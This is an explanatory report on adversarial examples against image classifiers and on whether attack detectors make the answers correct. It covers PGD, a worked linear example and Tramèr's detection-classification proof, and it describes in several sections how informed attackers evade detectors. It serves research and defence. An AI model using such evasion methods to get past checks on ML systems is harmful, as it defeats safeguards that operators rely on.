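# Whether detecting adversarial examples removes their effect on vision models

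## What an adversarial example is and what detecting one can mean

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately altered so that a vision model mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the phenomenon back to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Researchers have also fooled models without editing an image file, using black and white stickers against road-sign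 classifiers and printed eyeglass frames against face recognition.

Some defences try to make the model give the right answer despite the attack. Others try to notice the attack, usually with a detector, a component that outputs whether an input has been attacked. A person who learns that a photograph is doctored can look again and allow for it. The question in this report is whether a vision model similarly stops misreading an image once the system has the information that someone altered it. "Awareness" of an attack will mean only that this information is available to the system in some form, without implying consciousness.

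### How an attack works

The perturbation is the difference between the attacked image and the original. With no limit on it, the attacker could paint in a different object, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They mostly measure it with the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest change to any one colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value in the image by up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers need not respect such a limit. For that reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the ℓ∞ setting and similar ones highly limited, but they defend their use, arguing that a model that fails under so tight a restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

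To find a harmful perturbation, the attacker needs to know which way to push each value. In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model and can compute this directly. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats one small step:

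xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the current image, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The method moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the usual first test.

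In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes the perturbation on another model and tries it on the target. This often works because different models tend to fail on the same altered images.

An attacker may know about a defence, so in an adaptive evaluation the tester assumes that they do and designs the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without this step to be "of very limited utility", and past results support them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that built tailored attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

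Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks more than 120 models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, and invites submissions of adaptive attacks where AutoAttack seems too weak.

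### An example small enough to do by hand

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 1, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier that tells cats from dogs multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or -0.01, with some of each, and that the total for one picture of a cat is +0.5.

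The attacker has a budget of 8/255, about 0.031. They lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full amount (leaving aside values already at the end of the scale). A single such change takes about 0.0003 off the score, which is nothing. But there are 3,072 of them, and they all push the same way:

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46, and the label changes to "dog". A change of a little over 4/255 per value would have been enough to flip the label.

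Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, an attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. The budget ε stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with n. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for weights that point in a random direction, which is that in high dimensions the perturbation that crosses the boundary is likely to be small. The attack works because the changes are coordinated. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017, nearly thirty times too little to flip this picture's label.

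Real classifiers behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. One of their deep networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of an attack.

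Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier also has a perfect detector, which outputs "attacked" for the altered picture. The classifier's score is still −0.46 and its label is still "dog", because the score is a sum of 3,072 products and none of them depends on the detector's output.

Suppose an engineer makes the detector's flag one more input to the classifier, adding +1 to the score whenever the detector fires. The attacked cat's score rises from −0.46 to +0.54, so it is classified correctly. But if an attack has pushed a dog picture from −0.5 to +0.46, the flag raises its score to +1.46, further into the wrong class. Adding the same constant to the score of every attacked image cannot correct errors in both directions.

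Reversing the label on every flagged picture would fix both of these, but it would mislabel pictures on which the attack had failed. For example, if an attack lowers a cat picture's score from +1.5 to +0.54, the classifier still labels it a cat, and reversal would change that label to dog. An attacker who knew about the reversal would aim for this result by making a change that sets off the detector without changing the classifier's label. With ten classes instead of two, there is no obvious label to reverse to, because ruling out the current one leaves nine. Correcting the label requires information about what the picture shows, which the detector's one-bit flag does not contain.

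### Where the information can sit

Information that an input is adversarial can be in a separate detector or in three other places. These places differ mainly in whether the information is connected to the computation that produces the model's answer.

One place to look for signs of an attack is the network's own hidden layers. A deep network transforms an image in stages, and the numbers at each intermediate stage are its activations. *GraphRectify* (2026) reviews earlier detection work and concludes that these activations contain useful signs of an attack beyond the confidence of the final answer. A researcher can read out these signs, but the later layers do not necessarily use them. Ordinary training adjusts those layers to get clean images right and does not reward them for treating a suspicious pattern differently.

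The model can also get this information during training. In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacked images paired with their correct labels. This changes the model's weights, so it computes a different sum and doesn't need a flag when it is later given an attacked image. In the cat-and-dog example, the 0.01s would change.

The last place is the prompt, which exists only for models that take text. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images and text together and answers in text. The user can write in the prompt that the picture may be doctored. An application's developer can do the same in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and normally comes before the user's input. Here the information does enter the computation, because the model processes the warning's words along with the image.

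### Flagged, withheld, corrected

"The system caught the attack" can describe three different results. The system may flag the image, meaning its detector outputs "attacked". It may withhold its answer, which researchers call rejection. Or it may give the right answer on the attacked image, which is correction. A system can score high on one of these and fail completely at the next.

Detectors can flag adversarial examples very well, at least when the attacks take no account of the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports tests on an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector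 scored 0.982 on PGD and 0.972 on AutoAttack, both strong attacks, but 0.880 on the fast gradient sign method, a cruder one-step attack. These figures measure how well the detector separates attacked images from clean ones, not how many images the ResNet-18 labelled correctly.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and concluded that such attacks would almost never succeed in practice. This is a fair point if the system can reject the images it flags and the attacker targets only the classifier, ignoring the detector. But a system that has to classify every image will still misclassify the ones it flags.

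A system that rejects flagged images gives no answer where it might have given a wrong one. If 100 attacked images all fool a classifier and the detector catches 95, the system gives five wrong answers instead of 100. That makes it much safer, but it still gives no right answers on the attacked images. The system also rejects some clean images. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, and one image in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 images the system rejects 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a rejecting defence to show how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold tightens. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes the same trade-off as one between the quality of the answers and the share of inputs the model answers, which researchers have to judge together.

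Leaving an input unclassified is often acceptable, because someone else can take over. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the cases it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple techniques such as cropping and blurring.

A self-driving car has no analyst to review flagged signs, so it has to identify the original sign itself. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the example of a tampered stop sign. If the car flags the sign and discards it, it drives on through the junction. If it brakes at every flagged sign, it will stop in the middle of the road when the attacker tampers with a speed-limit sign instead.

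Their own method might supply the missing information by attacking the flagged image again, lowering the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes. Attackers who keep their perturbations small tend to leave the image just across the boundary from its true class, so the new label is often the right one. The flag only tells the system when to run this second attack, which produces the label. The second attack is less dependable when the first has left the image far from the boundary, as some attacks without access to the model's gradients do.

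### The question, and why the answer may depend on the model

The question is whether a model that gives a wrong answer on an attacked image will give the right one once the system has information that someone attacked the image. That information can come from a detector, the model's own hidden layers, its training or its prompt. A further question is whether the model still gives the right answer when the attacker knows about this setup.

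Running a detector beside an ordinary classifier doesn't change the classifier's label for an image. No experiment is needed to show this, because the classifier is a fixed function of the image. Similarly, a person can know that two lines are equal and still see one as longer. Correcting the label requires changing the system, by using different weights, cleaning up the image, or connecting the detector's flag to the network in a way that does more than add a constant.

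The case of a VLM is less clear-cut. Its weights are fixed too, but its answer depends on the text as well as the image, so a warning in the prompt can change the output without retraining. The model might decline to answer, or describe the picture piece by piece before naming what is in it. But in the common design, a vision encoder first turns the image into a set of vectors without reference to the text, and the language model then processes those vectors together with the prompt. The perturbation has therefore already altered the vectors before the warning has any effect. If they still contain traces of the true content, an instruction could in principle lead the language model to rely on those traces instead. But if the attack has replaced that content, the model can become more cautious but can't recover the right answer from the vectors.

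## A detector attached to an image classifier

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tested whether a neural network could learn to recognise adversarial examples that people cannot tell from ordinary photographs. They left an existing image classifier unchanged and attached a second, much smaller network to it, which outputs the estimated probability that someone has attacked the image. Researchers still build detectors of this kind. A detector trained on one network's activations does not work reliably on another's, so the recent *GraphRectify* provides a method for moving a detector from an old classifier to its replacement.

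### How the detector works

The main classifier was a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. An image passes through one initial layer, then three groups of layers, then a final step that produces the label. The layers output grids of activations, with 32 by 32 positions up to the end of the first group, 16 by 16 after the second and 8 by 8 after the third.

Metzen and colleagues tried the detector at five points, from the raw image to the output of the third group. For most attacks it worked best just after the first group, where the activations already encode more than raw colour but still cover the image at full resolution. The exception was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. The detector recognised DeepFool images best from the output of the third group.

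The researchers first trained the classifier on clean images. They then computed an adversarial example from every training image, which gave them a set that was half clean and half adversarial. Finally, they froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector to tell the two halves apart.

The detector takes activations from the classifier and sends nothing back, so a classifier that labels an adversarial image of a cat "dog" does so whether the detector outputs 0.02 or 0.98.

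### How well it detected attacks

The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with the one-step fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version of it, and DeepFool. They ran all three under the ℓ∞ norm and the last two also under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. For the one-step and ten-step attacks under ℓ∞, the limit on the change to each colour value ranged from 1/255 to 4/255 of the full scale, at most half of the 8/255 that later became common.

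Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing would give 50%. The detector's accuracy was above 80% against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against every attack that pushed it below 10%. The classifier still mislabelled more than nine in ten images from the latter attacks, even though the detector usually identified them as attacked.

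To see whether this held for larger photographs, they took ten random classes from ImageNet and attached a detector to VGG16, another standard classifier. The detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except the weakest setting of the ten-step ℓ2 attack, where it did no better than guessing. This seems to have been a failure of training, because a detector trained on a version of the attack with three times the budget recognised the weak version 78% of the time.

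Metzen and colleagues suggest that the detector can recognise even such small changes because the attacks they tested are regular. On their account, each attack pushes an image away from where natural images lie and towards a nearby class boundary, and the detector learns to recognise movement in those directions. If so, an attacker who chose perturbations in a less regular way would be harder to detect.

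The results on unfamiliar attacks fit this explanation fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the ten-step attack also recognised the one-step attack, but one trained on the one-step attack did not generalise to the ten-step attack. Detectors trained on small perturbations usually coped with larger ones, while those trained on large perturbations mostly failed on smaller ones. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* gives the accuracy for every pairing of training and test attack on the ImageNet classes. A detector trained on the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks, while one trained on the one-step attack scored only 61% on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, however, the detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly, so a defender who did not know which attack was coming could not have used the results from one dataset to choose a training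 attack for the other.

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to both networks, who tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. Even with a budget of one step out of 255, this attacker could reduce the classifier's accuracy below 30% while keeping the detector's close to chance. They then retrained the detector against such an attacker, computing new attacks throughout training, and the detector's accuracy stayed above 70% however the attacker balanced the two aims. They pointed out that full access is a strong assumption, because a system normally has to show users its labels but can hide its detector's output.

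### What rejection does to the answers

Metzen and colleagues write that detection "does not directly allow classifying adversarial examples correctly" and recommend a fallback, such as having a person check an identity when the detector in a face-recognition system fires. How much detection helps depends on what the system then does with the image.

Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered images, the classifier gets all of them wrong, and the system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image.

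| Detector | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 90% | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Catches 99% | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Catches everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

A better detector moves images from the first column to the second, but never into the third.

Rejecting flagged images can also reduce the number of right answers. When Metzen and colleagues scored the detector against attackers who ignored it, they counted altered images as attacks even if the classifier still got them right. Suppose the classifier gets 300 of 1,000 altered images right, and the detector flags 90% of them regardless of whether the attack worked. The system then withholds 630 of the 700 wrong answers and 270 of the 300 right ones, leaving 70 wrong and 30 right.

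The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose 10 images in a stream of 100,000 are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of clean images. The system withholds nine attacks and about 5,000 clean images, so only about one flag in 560 is genuine. A person who spends a minute on each flagged image would need about 83 hours to review them all. For at least half of the flags to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean image in 11,000.

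Accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial doesn't show how many clean images a detector wrongly flags. Two detectors could both score 90%, one by catching every attack but flagging 20% of clean images, the other by catching 80% of attacks and flagging no clean images. On the stream of 100,000 images, the first would withhold about 20,000 harmless images and the second none.

### Ten detectors re-examined

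Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the reliability of the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on the subject, including that of Metzen and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Three of the methods used a second neural network. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. Two used other statistical tests, one added randomness to the network, and one blurred the image. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

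The researchers considered three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows what type of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.

Even when the attacker knew nothing of the detector, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their published results suggested. Carlini and Wagner tested them with their own attack, which is stronger than the fast gradient sign method. Their version of the Metzen detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. In the stream of 100,000 images above, it would withhold about 28,000 harmless images to catch eight attacks.

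These figures may be somewhat unfair to the original. Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train and reported the best version they could produce. They had to rebuild most of the ten methods because the code for seven was not public.

The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Fooling both the classifier and the Metzen detector required a perturbation about 34% larger on average than fooling the classifier alone, but people still could not see it.

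The most resistant method used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector runs the same image through the network many times and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a perturbation about five times as large to evade it. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence they tested that was "not completely broken", though their attack succeeded 98% of the time and its changes to CIFAR-10 images remained invisible.

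Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. To simulate an attacker with partial knowledge, Carlini and Wagner trained two Metzen-type detectors on separate halves of the MNIST data and attacked one of them with full access. Of the images that fooled the first detector, 84% also fooled the second, and a somewhat larger perturbation raised this to 98%. This weakens the argument for keeping a detector's output internal, because an attacker can train a substitute.

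One of the failed detectors appeared to work for the wrong reason. It used principal component analysis to separate clean digits from attacked ones on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels of a clean image are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, the method found no difference between clean and attacked images.

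Another method measured how closely an image's activations resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that inherently separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Detectors that used a second neural network did worst. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can plausibly fool two. In 2022, Florian Tramèr published a proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, which gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty.

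Carlini and Wagner ended with rules for anyone proposing a new detector:

- Test it against the strongest known attacks, and use the fast gradient sign method only as a first check.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot get past it.
- Report the share of attacks caught together with the share of clean images wrongly flagged, including at least the share caught when the false alarm rate is 1%.
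- Use more data than MNIST.
- Publish the code.

These rules test whether an attacker can get a wrong answer past the detector. They don't measure how often the system gives the right answer on attacked images, so a detector could satisfy all of them even if the system never got an attacked image right.

### Detectors built on CLIP

Two detectors from 2026 use CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. CLIP can therefore measure how well any sentence matches a picture. Like Metzen's detector, both leave the attacked model unchanged, but they don't need access to its hidden layers.

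Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, compare each image with ten sentences such as "An image with noise" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". They first measure how well the sentences match 200 clean images, and use the results to set a normal range for each sentence and to decide how to combine the ten similarities into one score. The detector needs no information about the classifier it protects, and they call it zero-shot because they do not train it on attacked images.

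The label is slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the ten sentences by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set. The choice matters a great deal. "A noisy image" was useless against every attack they tried, although it means practically the same as the first sentence on their list. The detector evidently depends on quirks in how CLIP represents particular phrases, and a new kind of attack might require different phrases.

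The detector's performance depends on the attack. For attacks on a Wide-ResNet with a budget of 8/255, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on PGD and 0.998 on AutoAttack. Its AUROC was only 0.78 on DeepFool and on Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent classifier, the figures for those two attacks fell to about 0.63, not far above guessing. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from these two attacks tend to follow the edges of objects, while those from PGD look more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive.

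In all of Krakover and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector, so their results correspond to the easiest of the three 2017 conditions for the detector. It may be realistic in some settings to assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but five of the ten early detectors looked good under a similar assumption and added no protection once it was dropped.

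The experiments also do not measure what the classifier answered or how many answers a system would withhold. Every result is an AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. CLIP, which is a separate model from the classifier, can also classify images by comparing them with captions that name each class. It might have been able to reclassify flagged images, but Krakover and colleagues used it only for the detection score.

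Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a detector to protect CLIP-style models used as classifiers. The detector compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It examines the whole pattern of similarities rather than checking whether the image looks noisy, on the assumption that an attack which makes a ship resemble a frog will also change the image's similarity to many other concepts.

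The detector summarises this pattern in 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of them describe how strongly the image matches each category. The others include measures of whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the pattern differs from that of clean images, and how much it changes when the detector shifts the image slightly, blurs it or adjusts its contrast. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

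When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1 across three datasets, three versions of the model and five attacks. A detector trained only on PGD still scored at least 0.90 on the other four attacks, so it generalised better than many of the detectors from 2017. In one test on CIFAR-10, it caught 92.85% of PGD attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean images. The checks with shifted and blurred images contributed most. The detector caught 74% of attacks using only the category scores and 88% with these checks added, but the checks also made it slower because the model has to process four versions of every image.

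A much simpler method flags images when the model's confidence in its answer is low. It beat the 43-number detector in several comparisons on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but was far worse on STL-10, another set of photographs.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attackers who take the detector into account. Depending on the attack, the AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.81 and 0.86 on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between image vectors did worse under the same conditions, averaging between 0.65 and 0.75. Unlike most of the ten early methods, the detector keeps some of its value against an informed attacker. But even at an AUROC of 0.82, a randomly chosen attacked image looks less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one nearly a fifth of the time. The results for these attackers do not include the share of attacks caught at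 a fixed false alarm rate, which an operator would need to know.

The paper's accuracy figures are for the detector, and the model under attack stays frozen throughout, so this evaluation does not measure the final answer either. If 1,000 PGD images all fooled the model and the detector caught 92.85% of them, about 929 answers would be withheld, about 71 would be wrong, and none would be correct.

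### A detector trained against its own attacker

The same two researchers report the missing figures for a different detector in *Learning to Verify*. They start from a copy of the classifier and train it on attacks designed to fool both the original and the copy at once. The original then classifies each image, and the copy, called the verifier, estimates how probable that label is. If the estimate is too low, the system withholds the answer. Metzen's remedy in 2017 was also to train against an informed attacker, and here that training provides almost all of the protection. In one run on CIFAR-10, 99.8% of attacks got past the verifier without this training, and 53.8% did with it.

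Each test used 1,000 attacked images that the classifier had mislabelled. On CIFAR-10, with about 5.5% of clean images wrongly flagged, the system accepted about 572 wrong answers and withheld 428 when PGD attacks targeted both networks. It accepted about 956 under an ℓ2 attack, a type the verifier had not been trained on. On STL-10, the system accepted fewer wrong answers under the ℓ2 attack (376) than under PGD (513), so the weakness depends on the data as well as the attack.

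Older detection scores did far worse when attackers targeted them directly. These included the classifier's confidence and a simple detector that, like Metzen's, used the classifier's activations. Across three datasets, between 97% and 100% of attacks got past them. On CIFAR-10 their AUROC was 0.03 or lower, far worse than guessing, because the attacks made the altered images look more normal than clean ones.

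Vashagh and Razavi-Far train the verifier to recover the original label of each attacked image, so it may well label some of the flagged images correctly. But the system uses the verifier only to decide whether to accept the classifier's label, and the published tables give the verifier's accuracy only on clean images, where it is lower than the classifier's (85.7% compared with 93.4% on CIFAR-10). Using the verifier's label on flagged images might turn some withheld answers into correct ones, but through the verifier's adversarial training rather than through detection.

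## The proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detecting adversarial examples is closely tied to classifying them correctly, although many researchers have built detectors because withholding a wrong answer looks easier than finding the right one. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that holds up against every attack within some distance can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer on every attack within half that distance. This classifier would take far too long to run, but researchers can use the proof to judge whether a claim about a detector is believable.

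### Robustness when a system may reject

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system f, which outputs either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. The system is robust at an image x, up to distance ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the clean image x its correct label y.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it outputs either y or ⊥.

Requiring the correct label on the clean image rules out a system that rejects everything. The share of images at which the system fails is

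R(f) = E[ max 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

where the maximum runs over all altered images x̂ within ε of x. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so a single bad x̂ is enough for a failure, and E averages over images. An ordinary classifier has no ⊥ available and must output y everywhere within ε.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose the system is robust at x up to distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier, which sees only x̂, works in two steps:

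1. Run the system on x̂. If it outputs a label, give that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and give that image's label.

A label from step 1 is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x, where the system outputs only y or ⊥. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first, but its label will be correct too. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

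d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and every accepted image within ε of x has the label y.

The proof assumes that every point in a circle of radius ε around the clean image is either correctly labelled or rejected. The attacked image lies within ε/2 of the clean image, so a circle of radius ε/2 around the attacked image always contains the clean image and never extends beyond the larger circle.

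The linear cat-and-dog classifier from the first section is simple enough to check by hand. The clean cat picture scores +0.5, and changing every colour value by 4/255 shifts a score by up to 0.482. Suppose the system rejects any picture that scores between −0.482 and +0.482, so it accepts the clean cat. An attack with the full budget of 8/255 can lower the score only to −0.464, which the system rejects, so the system is robust at this picture up to 8/255. An attack of 4/255 can lower the score to +0.018, which the system also rejects. Searching up to 4/255 from that attacked picture covers scores from −0.464 to +0.5. The only accepted scores in that range are above +0.482, so any accepted picture the search finds is classified as "cat".

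Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 000 for cat and 111 for dog, a receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a system that is robust with rejection up to ε. The system rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, and otherwise gives the classifier's label. If the system accepted an attacked image within ε of x and gave it a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of the attacked one would have the same wrong label, including the image halfway between it and x. This cannot happen, because the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right.

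Building a detector from a classifier lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the system rejects clean images that lie close to a class boundary. The cat-and-dog rule, for instance, would reject a clean cat image that scored +0.4. Building a classifier from a detector does not lower clean accuracy.

A certified classifier offers a practical way to build a robust detector from a robust classifier. For some images, it provides a proof that no change up to a given size alters the label, and the system can reject every other image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 classifier improved detection even though the detection method stayed the same, which agrees with the theory.

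### What the theorem gives and what it leaves out

Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs, and it has 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would treat A as an extraordinary claim. B is harder to judge because it faces a larger perturbation but has an easier task. The theorem shows that anyone with B could build a classifier as robust as A if running time did not matter, so researchers should be as suspicious of B as they are of A.

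Running time matters to anyone who wants the right answers. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can be set in nine ways, which gives about 10^2,931 images to search. A gradient method such as PGD could look for an accepted image without trying them all, but with a deep network it is not guaranteed to find one. If the detector is less robust than claimed, the search may also end on an accepted image with the wrong label. And if the attacker moves the image by more than ε/2, the theorem guarantees only that the system will not accept a wrong answer.

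Nobody could run the classifier that the proof constructs, but Tramèr argues that it would still be surprising because it needs no additional training data, and data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that one artificial classification task requires more data for robustness, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help much with ordinary images. Anyone who expects it would has less reason to doubt defence B.

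### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr then applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so he estimated it from three error rates:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (clean images wrongly flagged + attacks missed + clean images mislabelled)

Raghuram and colleagues, for example, published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that wrongly flagged up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks within an ℓ2 distance of 4. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. Subtracting these three error rates from 100%, the system's robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 56%, which implies a computationally inefficient classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The subtraction may count the same image more than once, so the implied accuracy could be even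 higher.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The exceptions were the 2019 detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues. The table compares these two with the Raghuram detector and with two others that failed the check, from Miller and colleagues (2019) and Lee and colleagues (2018).

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
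|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

A claim can pass the check and still be wrong, since even a modest figure can be mistaken. If a claim fails, either the detector contains an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the figure is too high. The theorem does not show which, but other researchers had already broken several of the 12 with stronger attacks. Raghuram and colleagues also made a claim about MNIST digits that was impossible on its face. They tested at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of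 another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8.

The figures are inflated mainly because most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr read those results as estimates of the worst case, a stronger claim than some of the researchers may have intended. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that a detector can catch 95% of attacks by people who don't know about it, because such a detector does not imply a robust classifier.

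Certified defences allow a more reliable comparison because their figures are proven. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255 in 2020, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 37% with rejection at 8/255 in 2021. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%. Allowing rejection gave about the same accuracy at twice the distance, as the theorem suggests.

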